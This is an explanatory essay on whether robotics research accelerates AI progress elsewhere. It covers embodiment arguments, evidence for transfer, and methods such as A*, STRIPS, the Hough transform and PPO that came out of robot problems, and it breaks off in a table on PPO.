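# Does robotics research speed up AI progress in other fields?

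## What would it mean for robotics research to advance AI elsewhere?

Robotics is the design and study of machines that sense and act in the physical world. Since 2023, many robots have run on neural networks closely related to those behind chatbots, and researchers in both fields now use much the same methods. Work on robots might therefore also improve AI that has no body, such as AI that writes code or answers questions. Some developers count on this spillover and build robots as a way towards general-purpose AI, which can do many different kinds of task. Other people worry about it because they think general-purpose AI is dangerous and want more time to make it safe.

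In 2026 a final-year undergraduate in mathematics and computer science, who was considering a career in robotics research, asked on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Hacker News whether such work would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) any sooner. The student was especially interested in continual learning, the problem of getting a system to learn new skills one after another while keeping the old ones. The Hacker News post, *Does robotics capabilities research accelerate AGI timelines?*, published under the username themasterchief, gives a reason to think it would. Continual adaptation and the pursuit of long-term objectives may be useful well beyond physical tasks, so a method that produces them in a robot might also work in a system without a body.

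Few people answered, and they disagreed. The only early commenter on Hacker News thought battlefield robots would very likely reach AGI, because centres of power face threats to their existence. On LessWrong, where the post was first titled *is it unethical to work on robotics capabilities research*, a commenter thought abuse of the research very unlikely and saw a lot of good to do in robotics. Later replies there were more pessimistic. One commenter simply answered yes, arguing that natural selection arrived at general intelligence by refining a design for perceiving and moving around the physical environment. The replies also included a prediction that robots would help someone rule territory without people's consent, and a request that the student pick another career. The student said they had found little discussion of the question online.

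Several of these replies concern what people might do with robots, which is a separate matter. A robot army could be dangerous even if nobody learned anything about language models from robotics. Another LessWrong post, *understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, lists questions of this kind, such as who builds military robots at scale and how bad a cyberattack on widely deployed robots could get.

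The question matters more for the student's specialism, continual learning, than it would for, say, better gearboxes. Researchers often name continual learning as a major component that modern AI models lack, according to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference keynote. If robotics research supplied that component, developers of other AI would have good reason to use it.

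### From camera image to motor command

A robot's *policy* is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Engineers can train a policy by imitation, using recordings of a person steering the robot, or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for good outcomes. Many current policies start as a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and outputs text. A VLM gets its broad knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses very large amounts of data. Developers then train the VLM further to output robot movements, turning it into a vision-language-action model (VLA). Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* names Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use this design. Robot policies are a form of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts through a physical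 or simulated body.

Suppose a person tells a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen to place the dishes in the sink, and there is a cup on the counter. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) that does this job on robots with two arms, a wheeled base and four cameras. Software converts the camera images, the robot's joint angles and the spoken or typed request into lists of numbers. From these, the model produces a short piece of text that names the next subtask, such as "pick up the cup". A smaller network inside the model, the action expert, uses that text and the images to turn random numbers into a movement plan, correcting them in ten steps. The plan covers one second and has 50 entries, each with 18 or 19 numbers that set target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and a speed for the base. Simple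 controllers then compare each joint's actual position with its target and drive the motors to close the gap. The cycle repeats with new images.

With *o* for the observation, *c* for the command, *s* for the subtask and *a* for the movements, the policy has this form:

π(a, s | o, c) = π(s | o, c) × π(a | o, s)

The term π(s | o, c) is an ordinary task for a vision-language model, which takes an image o and a command c and writes a subtask s. Only π(a | o, s), which produces the movements a, needs a robot. The movements depend on the command only through the subtask, so if the model writes "pick up the plate", the hand reaches for the plate.

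According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), researchers build robot policies from VLMs because both take the same inputs, so the policy can inherit what the VLM learned from billions of images and captions on the web. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and adds an action expert with 860 million. In VLAs of this type, the action expert receives the scene only through the VLM, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) concludes that the VLM's understanding of the world directly limits the quality of the movements.

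### Four routes from robots to other AI

Robotics research could advance AI in other fields through ideas and algorithms, through data and skills in a model's weights, through software and computing infrastructure, or through people, money and research goals.

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a training method useful in both robotics and language-model research. When a policy that copies recorded demonstrations makes a small mistake, it lands in a situation the recordings do not cover and makes further mistakes. In the worst case, the error grows with the square of the number of steps, as *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) explains, so a task ten times as long can produce a hundred times the error. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added to its data.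 The error then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. *GuideWalk* (2026) uses the method to teach a humanoid robot to walk and navigate over varied ground, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* applies it to agents that run on language models.

The match can be exact when a large language model is used to train a smaller one. In one set-up, the small model writes the start of an answer and the large one supplies probabilities for the next word. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) proves that a standard training objective for this set-up is the same as DAgger's training step, with the large model as the expert and the half-written answers as the situations. But a method's use in both fields does not show which field got it from the other. The history is clearer for some other methods, such as PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that researchers tested on simulated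 robots before others used it to train chatbots.

Robotics research might also advance AI elsewhere without producing a new idea, if a model trained on robot data applies what it learned to other tasks. *DM0* (2026), which presents a VLA, shows robot chores as questions and answers about an image. Given the goal "organize toys", for example, the answer is to pick up the toy car and place it in the storage box. Training on many such examples could conceivably make a model better at planning in general. It could also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Developers often guard against this by co-training, or training one model on robot data and other data together. Black and colleagues kept web data in the last stage of training for this reason.

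Robotics research could also advance AI elsewhere through software and computing infrastructure, though this route is less visible. A large VLA is slow, and a robot cannot stop mid-reach to wait for instructions, so Physical Intelligence argues for systems that compute the next movements while the robot carries out the current ones. A live voice assistant faces a similar deadline and might use similar software. A roboticist's essay, *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024), goes much further, arguing that if language models and robots pose the same engineering and infrastructure problems, AGI with a body and AGI without one should arrive at roughly the same time. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the problems really are the same, and even where they are, language-model engineers may well solve them first.

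The goals of robotics companies can direct people and money towards other AI research or away from it. In *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2022), on the same blog, the new head of AI at Halodi Robotics planned to create value for customers within one year, solve manipulation in five and "solve AGI" in twenty. A company with such a plan may fund general AI research with money raised for robots, and there is plenty of that money. Construction Physics reports that the startup NEURA Robotics raised $1.4 billion and Figure AI, another startup, raised $1 billion. But robotics can also take researchers away from other work, such as language models. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* recounts how five roboticists left Google to help found Physical Intelligence, because one of them, Karol Hausman, thought the problem needed an organisation with no other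 purpose.

### What would count as evidence

Transfer out of robotics means that robot research or robot data improves AI on tasks that involve no robot. Transfer into robotics means that advances in language, vision or other AI improve robots. Both make the fields look closely linked, but only transfer out is relevant to the student's worry.

Some of the most striking demonstrations are of transfer from other areas of AI into robotics. In 2023, Google researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of three celebrities and told a robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. According to Understanding AI, the robot did so even though no robot data had included her, because its underlying vision-language model had learned about her from the web. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model OpenAI released in September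 2026, briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. However, it pauses for seconds before each movement and is too slow for most robot work. A 2026 essay, *how frontier ai models could leapfrog*, describes a hypothetical robotics lab that uses a future model to build a highly realistic simulation and trains its robots there.

Continual learning, the student's own subject, provides a controlled example. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares three versions of one robot model as they learn simulated tasks in sequence. All three also retrain on a stored sample of about a fifth of the old data. The version that started from scratch succeeded on about 66% of attempts, the version that started from a VLM on 90%, and the version that added large-scale robot pretraining to the VLM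 start on 86%. On this measure, the whole improvement came from the VLM, which was developed outside robotics, although robot pretraining did reduce forgetting in a test with a far smaller stored sample. Forgetting may be worse on physical robots. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argues that existing evaluations overestimate how well VLAs resist it.

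To establish transfer out of robotics, researchers could run that kind of experiment in reverse. They would build two models that differ only in whether their training included robot data, give both the same amount of training, and compare them on tasks that don't involve a robot. Without equal training, a gain might come from the extra training rather than the robot data. The choice of test also matters, because some tests can miss the effect of the added data. When Black and colleagues removed web data from the training of π0.5, its performance on household chores did not change significantly, but it became much worse at following commands about kinds of object that were missing from its robot data.

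Gains can also come from near or far transfer. Near transfer improves tasks that resemble the training task, as when a model that has practised reaching for cups gets better at judging distances in a photograph. Far transfer improves tasks that don't resemble it, such as writing code. The student's worry is justified only if robotics research produces far transfer or a method general enough to work on any kind of data, since better judgement of distance would not by itself bring general-purpose AI much closer. Evidence of far transfer would be a gain across a broad set of unrelated tests, chosen before the experiment so that researchers can't report only the tests that happened to improve.

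Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) come close to such a design in *RL's Razor*, though they were looking for losses in old abilities. They tested whether reinforcement learning causes more of this loss than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. They also trained a VLA to pick up a can, but tested it only on opening and closing drawers. The models forgot less with reinforcement learning. Only the language-model tests could have detected far effects, because the robot test was limited to near ones.

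Even a well-documented spillover may have made little difference. The counterfactual effect of a piece of research is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Here, that means how much sooner, if at all, general-purpose AI arrives because of the robot work. Historians can establish that a spillover occurred from dated papers, citations, reused code and the accounts of people who borrowed the idea, but these sources don't show when general-purpose AI would arrive without the robot work. Estimating that date requires evidence about whether other groups were close to the same result, how long they would have needed, and whether the problem arises only with robots.

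*RL's Razor* shows what such evidence looks like. It notes that another group reported at the same time that reinforcement learning forgets less, so the field would have had that finding anyway. The other group credited learning from wrong answers. *RL's Razor* traced the effect to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own outputs for training, which keeps the model close to the original. The further a model's outputs on the new task drift from the original's, the more it forgets. Without the paper, that explanation might have taken longer to appear. But three of the paper's four main tasks used language models and only one used a robot, so a laboratory with no robots could have found it too. If a student had made a similar discovery on robots, it would have sped up general-purpose AI only by the time such a laboratory still needed to find it, which might be years or a few weeks.

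## Why do some people expect robots to be a route to general AI?

Some roboticists build robots because they hope to create general AI. Hans Moravec programmed the Stanford Cart, a camera on wheels that took about five hours to cross a large room. Even so, he argued in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980) that roving vehicles were on the direct path to human-level AI, because almost all intelligent things in nature are large, mobile animals.

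People who argue this way often conflate three claims. The first is that general intelligence requires a body. Brooks (1990) argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, and that typed input and output do not provide them. The second is that a body is sufficient, so a machine that learned to get around would eventually become intelligent. Moravec came close to this claim in *Robots That Rove* (1984), writing that "intelligence seems to follow from mobility". The third and weakest claim is that a body helps. In *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (1990), Moravec called work on mobile robots only "one of the best ways" to reach general AI.

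If general AI requires a body, it cannot arrive until robotics is good enough, and many advances in robotics could bring it closer. But developers can build general AI without a body if having one merely helps, in which case robotics research matters only as much as it helps them.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a generally intelligent machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, which by definition takes a body. Other people would accept an AI that could do any job a remote worker does. The harder question is whether an AI of that kind, which only has to work through a computer, needs robots at any point in its development. The case that it does has five premises:

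1. Evolution built intelligence on top of perception and movement, so engineers should expect to do the same (Moravec and Brooks).
2. Words mean nothing to a system that cannot connect them to things it has sensed (the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad).
3. Acting on the world reveals what causes what, which reading and watching often cannot (an argument from the study of causal inference).
4. The physical world punishes mistakes, so work on robots produces robust methods (Moravec).
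5. Robots could collect data that the internet does not contain (Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence).

### Evolution and Moravec's paradox

*Robots That Rove* compares animals that evolved intelligence separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived before brains or eyes existed. Octopuses have big brains and excellent eyes, and small octopuses can learn to open a container of food. Clams are molluscs like octopuses, but they stay in one place and have shown no sign of intelligence. Birds also evolved intelligence, using different brain regions from mammals.

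These cases show that intelligence and movement go together in animals. But every animal has to find food and avoid predators, so natural selection could never have favored one that only read and wrote, whereas engineers can build a machine that does only that. The comparison is also evidence that having a body isn't enough to produce high intelligence. Insects have existed for 450 million years by Brooks's dates, yet Moravec estimates that the smartest have only a million brain cells.

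Brooks's own argument is based on the timeline of evolution. Vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks infers that reasoning and language are "rather simple" once an animal can sense its surroundings and move through them. He considers the objection that evolution sped up once it had symbols, so perhaps AI researchers can start there. He answers that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than robots built his way. That is evidence about how to build a robot, but it doesn't show whether a system with no robot to control also needs to start with sensing and movement.

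The same evolutionary story underlies *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement in the real world.

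Moravec's paradox is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI needs a body, though advocates of embodiment often cite it. If machines can reason well while they still see and move badly, then reasoning does not require a body. Erdil (2024) defends a version of the paradox with this consequence in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, arguing that natural selection produced outstanding algorithms only for skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, mostly perception and movement. Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and much of software engineering, before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Progress in mathematics since then fits the forecast.

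Erdil's comparison of the brain with the genome also suggests that robotics could contribute better algorithms. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and recording their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. Evolution therefore cannot have written knowledge of the world directly into the brain, and could only shape the brain's structure and the way it learns. Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in its first 30 years. Leading AI models in 2024 already used more operations than that, and far more data than a brain does, so the brain must have some better algorithms.

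If those algorithms evolved for perception and movement, roboticists might be the ones to rediscover them, and a method for learning from little data would be valuable in every field. But this argument for spillover depends on the algorithms being general. Erdil notes that the brain runs several algorithms, some of them worse than their AI counterparts, and the ones that control an arm may be of little use for anything else.

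Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) rejects the paradox. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and Narayanan argues that it seems true only because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that machines can learn without common sense. This would support the case for embodiment if common sense required a body, but Narayanan does not claim that it does. In January, Narayanan called expert-level reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research "still very much unsolved". AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, but a computer can check a proof, and Narayanan had suggested that AI reasoning might be weakest where no such check exists.

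### Does meaning require a body?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks how symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who read its output. He gives the example of someone who speaks no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown words, so the learner never reaches a meaning.

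In Harnad's proposed solution, a system first learns from sensory input to detect the features that distinguish horses from donkeys, and attaches the word "horse" to the animals it detects as horses. Once it has learned enough words this way, it can learn others from descriptions alone. A system that recognises horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes". Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn to detect the features.

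The proposal supports the case for robotics less than it may seem to. Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that his problem, unlike some related arguments, applied only to symbolic AI. His solution also depends much more on sensing than on acting. A vision-language model that learns from captioned photographs already does something like what he described, and it needs at most a camera.

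In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) argues that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes, though he admits surprise at how much it can do. He says its words are grounded only indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text, and that this grounding is "parasitic" on their experience of seeing and handling things. Harnad distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. One covers only conversation, while the other also requires the machine to do everything a person can do physically and to have its language grounded in those abilities.

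In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that a mind could think without ever having sensed anything. Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" with no senses or mental images. Nothing obvious prevents it from judging that one plus one is two, or from proving that there are infinitely many primes. Philosophers and psychologists have good evidence that some concepts, such as red, depend on the senses or the body, but to rule out the pure thinker they would have to show that all concepts do, which Chalmers finds much less plausible. The pure thinker could not fully grasp what red looks like or know how to ride a bicycle, but if it had language, it could learn about Barack Obama, water and the laws of physics from what people tell it.

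Research on concepts mostly supports a mixed view, described in Ciaccio and Rinaldi's *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025), that people acquire concepts both by sensing and acting and from language alone. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that not all psychologists who favour grounding think a body is necessary. In AI, Pavlick's *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) treats the role of grounding as something to measure, arguing that if models with and without senses represent a concept in the same way, there is little reason to think grounding matters for that concept. Chalmers cites studies by Pavlick and others in which text-only models arranged colours and spatial directions in almost the same pattern as models that also had images.

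Much of this dispute is irrelevant to the student who worries about bringing general AI closer, because an AI could lack understanding in Harnad's sense and still write software or do research. Grounding affects when general AI arrives only if systems without it are worse at such work.

### Learning by acting, and from mistakes

A robot can run many experiments by pushing, dropping and pouring things, and experiments can often separate causal explanations that fit the same observations. For example, people carry umbrellas when the pavement is wet. Opening an umbrella does not wet the pavement, but a system that has only recorded the two together cannot always determine that. In the notation of causal inference, the probability of a wet pavement given that someone *has* an umbrella open, P(wet | umbrella), is high. The probability given that the system *opens* one itself, P(wet | do(umbrella)),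 is just the usual chance of a wet pavement.

Software can also intervene and observe the result. A coding agent does this when it changes one line of a program and runs it again, usually faster and more cheaply than a robot could. Written records also contain the results of other people's experiments, and Chalmers argues that a system with no senses beyond language could learn scientific laws from them. Causal learning is therefore a good reason to let AI systems act, but much of the action can happen inside a computer. Robots have an advantage in learning physical facts that nobody has written down, such as how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato.

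The claim that robots force researchers to build robust systems is stronger as a claim about engineering. The Stanford Cart moved about a metre at a time, and a typical journey took 20 moves, each of which had to succeed. If each move had independently had a 95% chance of success, the Cart would have finished only about 36% of its journeys (0.95²⁰). At 99%, it would have finished about 82%. Moravec discarded several promising vision methods because they were too unreliable and settled on one that compared overlapping measurements to map the surroundings from noisy images.

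Moravec also describes how a small mistake could endanger a robot sent to fetch a cup from behind the third door in a corridor. In his example, the robot fails to recognise the second door, which is badly lit and covered in posters, so its count is one short. It passes the right door and heads through the fourth, which opens onto a staircase. A separate process, which always watches for drops and can override the errand, saves the robot. Brooks similarly says there is "no slack" in the connection between a program and its sensors, and that every shortcut the designer takes makes the robot less competent.

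But the pressure to be robust does not always produce general methods. Moravec observed that most robot arms had become specialised, because an arm on an assembly line meets nearly the same conditions every time, which makes a cheap, narrow method a better choice than an expensive general one. Some problems are also specific to the hardware. Moravec's group built a robot called Pluto to continue the Cart's vision research, then found that nobody knew how to control its three independently steered wheel assemblies, which left it nearly immobile.

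Brooks's robots were robust without being generally intelligent. Two toy cars named Tom and Jerry could avoid obstacles, wander and chase moving objects, using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. They had bodies and coped with a changing world, but they could not do unrelated tasks such as planning a holiday. Like the Cart, software that works for hours without supervision has to get many steps right in a row. Its developers therefore have their own reasons to make each step reliable, and they can discover the problem without a robot.

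### Levine's sporks and the data that robots could supply

Developers of language models could start with text that was already online. But Lambert (2023) observes in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that researchers generally have to build robot datasets because they cannot scrape them from the web.

Real robot data is expensive, so researchers substitute simulations, videos of people doing chores, and recordings from handheld grippers that stand in for a robot's hand. Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) compares these substitutes to a spork, which serves as both a spoon and a fork but does neither job well.

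Levine argues that substitutes can supplement real robot data but cannot replace it. A person has to decide how the substitute corresponds to the robot, for example by matching the fingers in a video to a gripper. The model can then learn only behaviour that the substitute can show and the robot can perform, and this learning is useful only if the model treats the two settings as the same. More powerful models are better at telling the settings apart, so they are more likely to learn one way of acting for the substitute and another for the robot. Engineers can hide the differences, but this also removes information that the model could have used to generalise.

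Readers who responded to the essay disagreed about how much real data robots would still need. One argued that tennis players build most of their skill in drills and can play strong opponents afterwards. Another suggested that simulations might improve faster than models learn to recognize them.

If Levine is right, companies that want capable robots will have to deploy many of them. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Levine describes a flywheel in which robots that are useful enough to deploy collect experience, which makes them better, and he says this could begin "very soon". The robots would produce a large amount of data, unavailable online, about force, contact and the consequences of movement.

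This data would not necessarily improve AI outside robotics. The essay is about how to train robots, and its central principle is that a model learns a task best from data on that task. The same principle implies that programming is best learned from programming data. A recording of a robot folding towels would be a very poor substitute, and a powerful model could easily tell it from programming data. The essay does allow for robot data as a supplement that adds to a model's general knowledge, and a later section covers experiments on whether it helps in that way. Lambert suggests a different use for progress in robot learning, as a test of AI in general. If more data can overcome Moravec's paradox, there is very little he would bet against AI solving. But success in robotics could be good evidence that general AI is near even if robotics research had not sped up its arrival.

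### General models arrived without bodies

The main objection to the embodiment argument is that the most capable AI systems became so without first learning to move. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even slightly improving on standard approximate answers is extremely hard, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). That month, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI in November. Brooks expected expert knowledge and reason to be simple once a system could move around and react, but these systems acquired them without learning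 to do that first.

Advocates can reply that language models still depended on bodies, because they learned from text by people who had spent their lives seeing, walking and handling things. Harnad's account of parasitic grounding amounts to this, and Chalmers agrees that text carries an indirect form of sensory grounding. This may well explain why language models work, but it supports only the claim that someone needs a body. People already have bodies, so it gives no reason to think that developers also need robots.

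A better reply is that mathematics does not test physical skill. Writing a proof doesn't require dealing with friction or acting before something breaks. A model that succeeds at mathematics may still be unable to repair a boiler, and anyone who includes such work in the definition of general AI can fairly say that general AI has not arrived. GPT-6 Astra's brief lead on a robot-control benchmark suggests that a general model can acquire some physical competence after learning a great deal else, but the model's slowness shows that much of that competence is still missing.

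The remaining claim is that a body helps but isn't necessary. Chalmers considers a related question, whether adding images to a language model makes it better at tasks that involve only text. OpenAI tested GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, with and without image input on exams such as those for law students, and the scores were usually equal or very close. Chalmers finds the benefit "surprisingly small" and reasons that a powerful enough model should do about as well without images if it receives the same information in words.

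This is only weak evidence about robots, because GPT-4 is an old model and looking at pictures is different from acting. The argument about equal information also works only if the information exists in both forms. Robots might collect information about touch and movement that no text contains. A model trained on it would then know more about touch and movement, but that alone would be only near transfer.

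### Who expects it now

Some companies speak of robots and general AI together without saying that one leads to the other. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025, it described the robot models as a milestone towards solving AGI in the physical world. That is an ambition to give general AI a body, and most of the intelligence could still come from outside robotics. Halodi Robotics' plan to solve manipulation first and AGI later goes further, since it makes robots a step towards AGI. OpenAI closed one robotics team and later started another.

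Brooks's argument also has recent supporters, including Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology commentator who uses it to suggest that intelligence grounded only in symbols and text may remain fundamentally incomplete. Wladawsky-Berger also relies on the timeline of evolution as evidence, which has the same weakness as when Brooks used it in 1990.

In China, the best-known advocate is Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Zhu contrasts a parrot, which repeats what it hears after many examples, with a crow that works out how to use passing cars to crack nuts. The crow has a goal and understands enough about causes to reach it with few examples and no teacher. Zhu calls the crow's approach "small data, big task" and regards large language models as closer to the parrot. In 2024 the institute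 presented Tong Tong, a virtual child that lives in a simulated home and chooses its own tasks, such as wiping up spilled milk. Its researchers have proposed judging general AI by how well a system handles physical and social situations.

This argument supports building agents that pursue goals in a world they can affect. Tong Tong has no physical body, so robot hardware is not considered necessary even in this programme. The crow comparison may be a fairer criticism of the language models of a few years ago than of current ones, which have solved problems that nobody had solved before.

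The Chinese state supports embodied AI too. In March 2025, the government's annual work report named it as an industry of the future, alongside quantum technology and 6G. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, documents how China invests in language models while pursuing other paths to general AI. Such spending makes sense even for officials who doubt that robots lead to general AI, because factories and care homes could use the robots anyway, and a country that backs several approaches loses less if one fails.

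## Which methods used across AI were developed on robot problems?

Even if general AI doesn't need a body, robotics research could speed up other AI by supplying methods. Two cases are well documented. The first is Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on from 1966 to 1972. The second is a pair of reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO (2015) and PPO (2017), which researchers tested on simulated walking robots. Developers now use algorithms descended from PPO to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

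### What came out of Shakey

Shakey was a robot built from a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a laser rangefinder. A mainframe computer controlled it by radio as it pushed large painted blocks around half a dozen rooms. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) collects accounts by two of the project's leaders, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson. Hart recalls that SRI wanted a test bed for combining all the branches of AI, from vision to language, so Shakey was as much an AI project as a robotics one.

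To cross a room, Shakey needed a route around the obstacles. The team represented the possible routes as a network of waypoints and developed a method called A* to search it. A* gives each waypoint *n* a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the path from the start to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go, such as the straight-line distance to the goal. The search continues from the waypoint with the lowest score. For example, if waypoint P is 4 metres along one path and an estimated 5 metres from the goal, it scores 9. If Q is 2 metres along another path and an estimated 9 metres from the goal, it scores 11, so the search extends the path through P first. If h never overestimates the remaining distance, A* always finds the shortest route.

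Nilsson had first proposed using an existing method that relied only on h, and his colleague Bertram Raphael suggested adding g. Dijkstra's algorithm already used g alone. Shakey may not have needed the improvement. According to the Computer History Museum, basic searches were enough for the robot's simple problems, and the team designed A* to work in more complex environments too.

The leading journals rejected the A* paper, and a less prominent one published it in 1968. Programmers have since used A* and its variants to give driving directions, move characters in video games and plan routes for the Mars rover Curiosity, although many route planners now work faster by processing the map in advance. The use furthest from robotics came in 2003, when Dan Klein and Chris Manning used A* to speed up parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure.

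Shakey also needed to plan sequences of actions. The 1969 version did this by proving theorems, which was too slow for all but trivial plans, according to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*. This version also carried out its plans without checking whether they were working, so almost every long plan failed when a wheel slipped or a measurement was wrong.

Richard Fikes and Nilsson dealt with the first problem in 1971 with a planner called STRIPS. It describes each action by what must already be true, what stops being true and what becomes true. For example, moving block A from block C to block B requires that A is on C and that nothing is on top of A or B. Afterwards, A is no longer on C and B is no longer clear, but A is on B and C is clear. STRIPS treats everything else as unchanged, so it doesn't need to list the facts that an action leaves alone. A separate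 program, PLANEX, monitored the robot as it carried out the plan and replanned when something went wrong.

Nilsson writes that most modern planners use STRIPS rules or something derived from them, though not the original program. Planning systems built on the rules have scheduled production at an Australian brewery and chosen actions for video-game characters. But Fikes and Nilsson drew the ideas behind STRIPS from outside robotics, combining a strategy from the General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, with theorem-proving methods from question-answering research.

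The third result, the modern Hough transform, finds straight lines in images. Shakey's vision software produced noisy fragments of edges, which the team wanted to use to map the rooms and correct the robot's estimate of its position. In *How the Hough Transform Was Invented*, Hart (2009) traces the idea to a 1962 patent by Paul Hough, who wanted to automate the plotting of particle tracks in photographs. Hough's version converted each point in the image into a line in a second diagram. If the points lay on a straight line, their lines in the diagram crossed at a single point. For image lines at some orientations, however, that crossing was infinitely far away.

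Hart avoided this by describing a line with an angle θ and a distance ρ from the origin:

ρ = x cos θ + y sin θ

The points (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) lie on one line. At θ = 45°, all three give ρ ≈ 1.41. A computer can try many angles for every point and count how often each pair of θ and ρ comes up. A high count indicates a line. Carmakers have used the method to warn drivers who drift out of their lane. Physicists have used it to detect particle tracks at the Large Hadron Collider, which is close to Hough's original purpose.

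Some claims about Shakey's influence go further than its leaders' accounts. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*, a promotional article, lists Siri among the systems based on Shakey's technology, but Nilsson's list of the project's main achievements includes nothing on language. Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* (2017) quotes the plaque for that engineering award, which credits Shakey with influencing web server design. Nilsson doesn't mention that either. The claims about A*, STRIPS and the Hough transform are much better supported.

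Nilsson attributes Shakey's influence to the team having little existing software to use, so it had to invent what it needed. For instance, the team planned to use other people's computer vision but found that hardly any existed. A robotics team today can start from a vision-language model that someone else has trained, so it has less to invent. Continual learning may be an exception, because nobody has a complete solution that a roboticist could borrow.

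### How PPO works

A policy-gradient algorithm lets a policy act, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Choosing how much to change the policy at once is difficult. If an update is too large, a walking robot may start to fall over, and the next batch of training data will consist mostly of falls.

Schulman, Levine (who later wrote *Sporks of AGI*) and colleagues addressed this in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) by limiting how far the policy's action probabilities could move in one update. They tested the algorithm, TRPO, on a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker, whose policies controlled the torque (turning force) at each joint. TRPO learned all three gaits, while an older method, the natural policy gradient, did well on the swimmer but couldn't get the hopper or the walker to move forward.

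TRPO is complicated to run. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), at OpenAI, introduced PPO as a simpler way to get the same stability. For each action in the data, PPO calculates the following value, and training adjusts the policy to make the average as high as possible:

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The *clip* function leaves *r* alone if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Developers choose ε, and Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2. The other symbols have the same meaning for a robot and a language model:

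| Symbol | Meaning | Simulated walker | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | The current situation | Positions and speeds of the body and joints | The prompt and the answer so far |
| a | The action taken | Torques at the joints | The next token (a word or part of one) |
| r | Probability of *a* in *s* under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one | How much likelier those torques have become | How much likelier that token has become |
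| A | The advantage, or how much better the action turned out than expected | Positive if the robot moved forward more than expected | Positive if the answer scored higher than expected |

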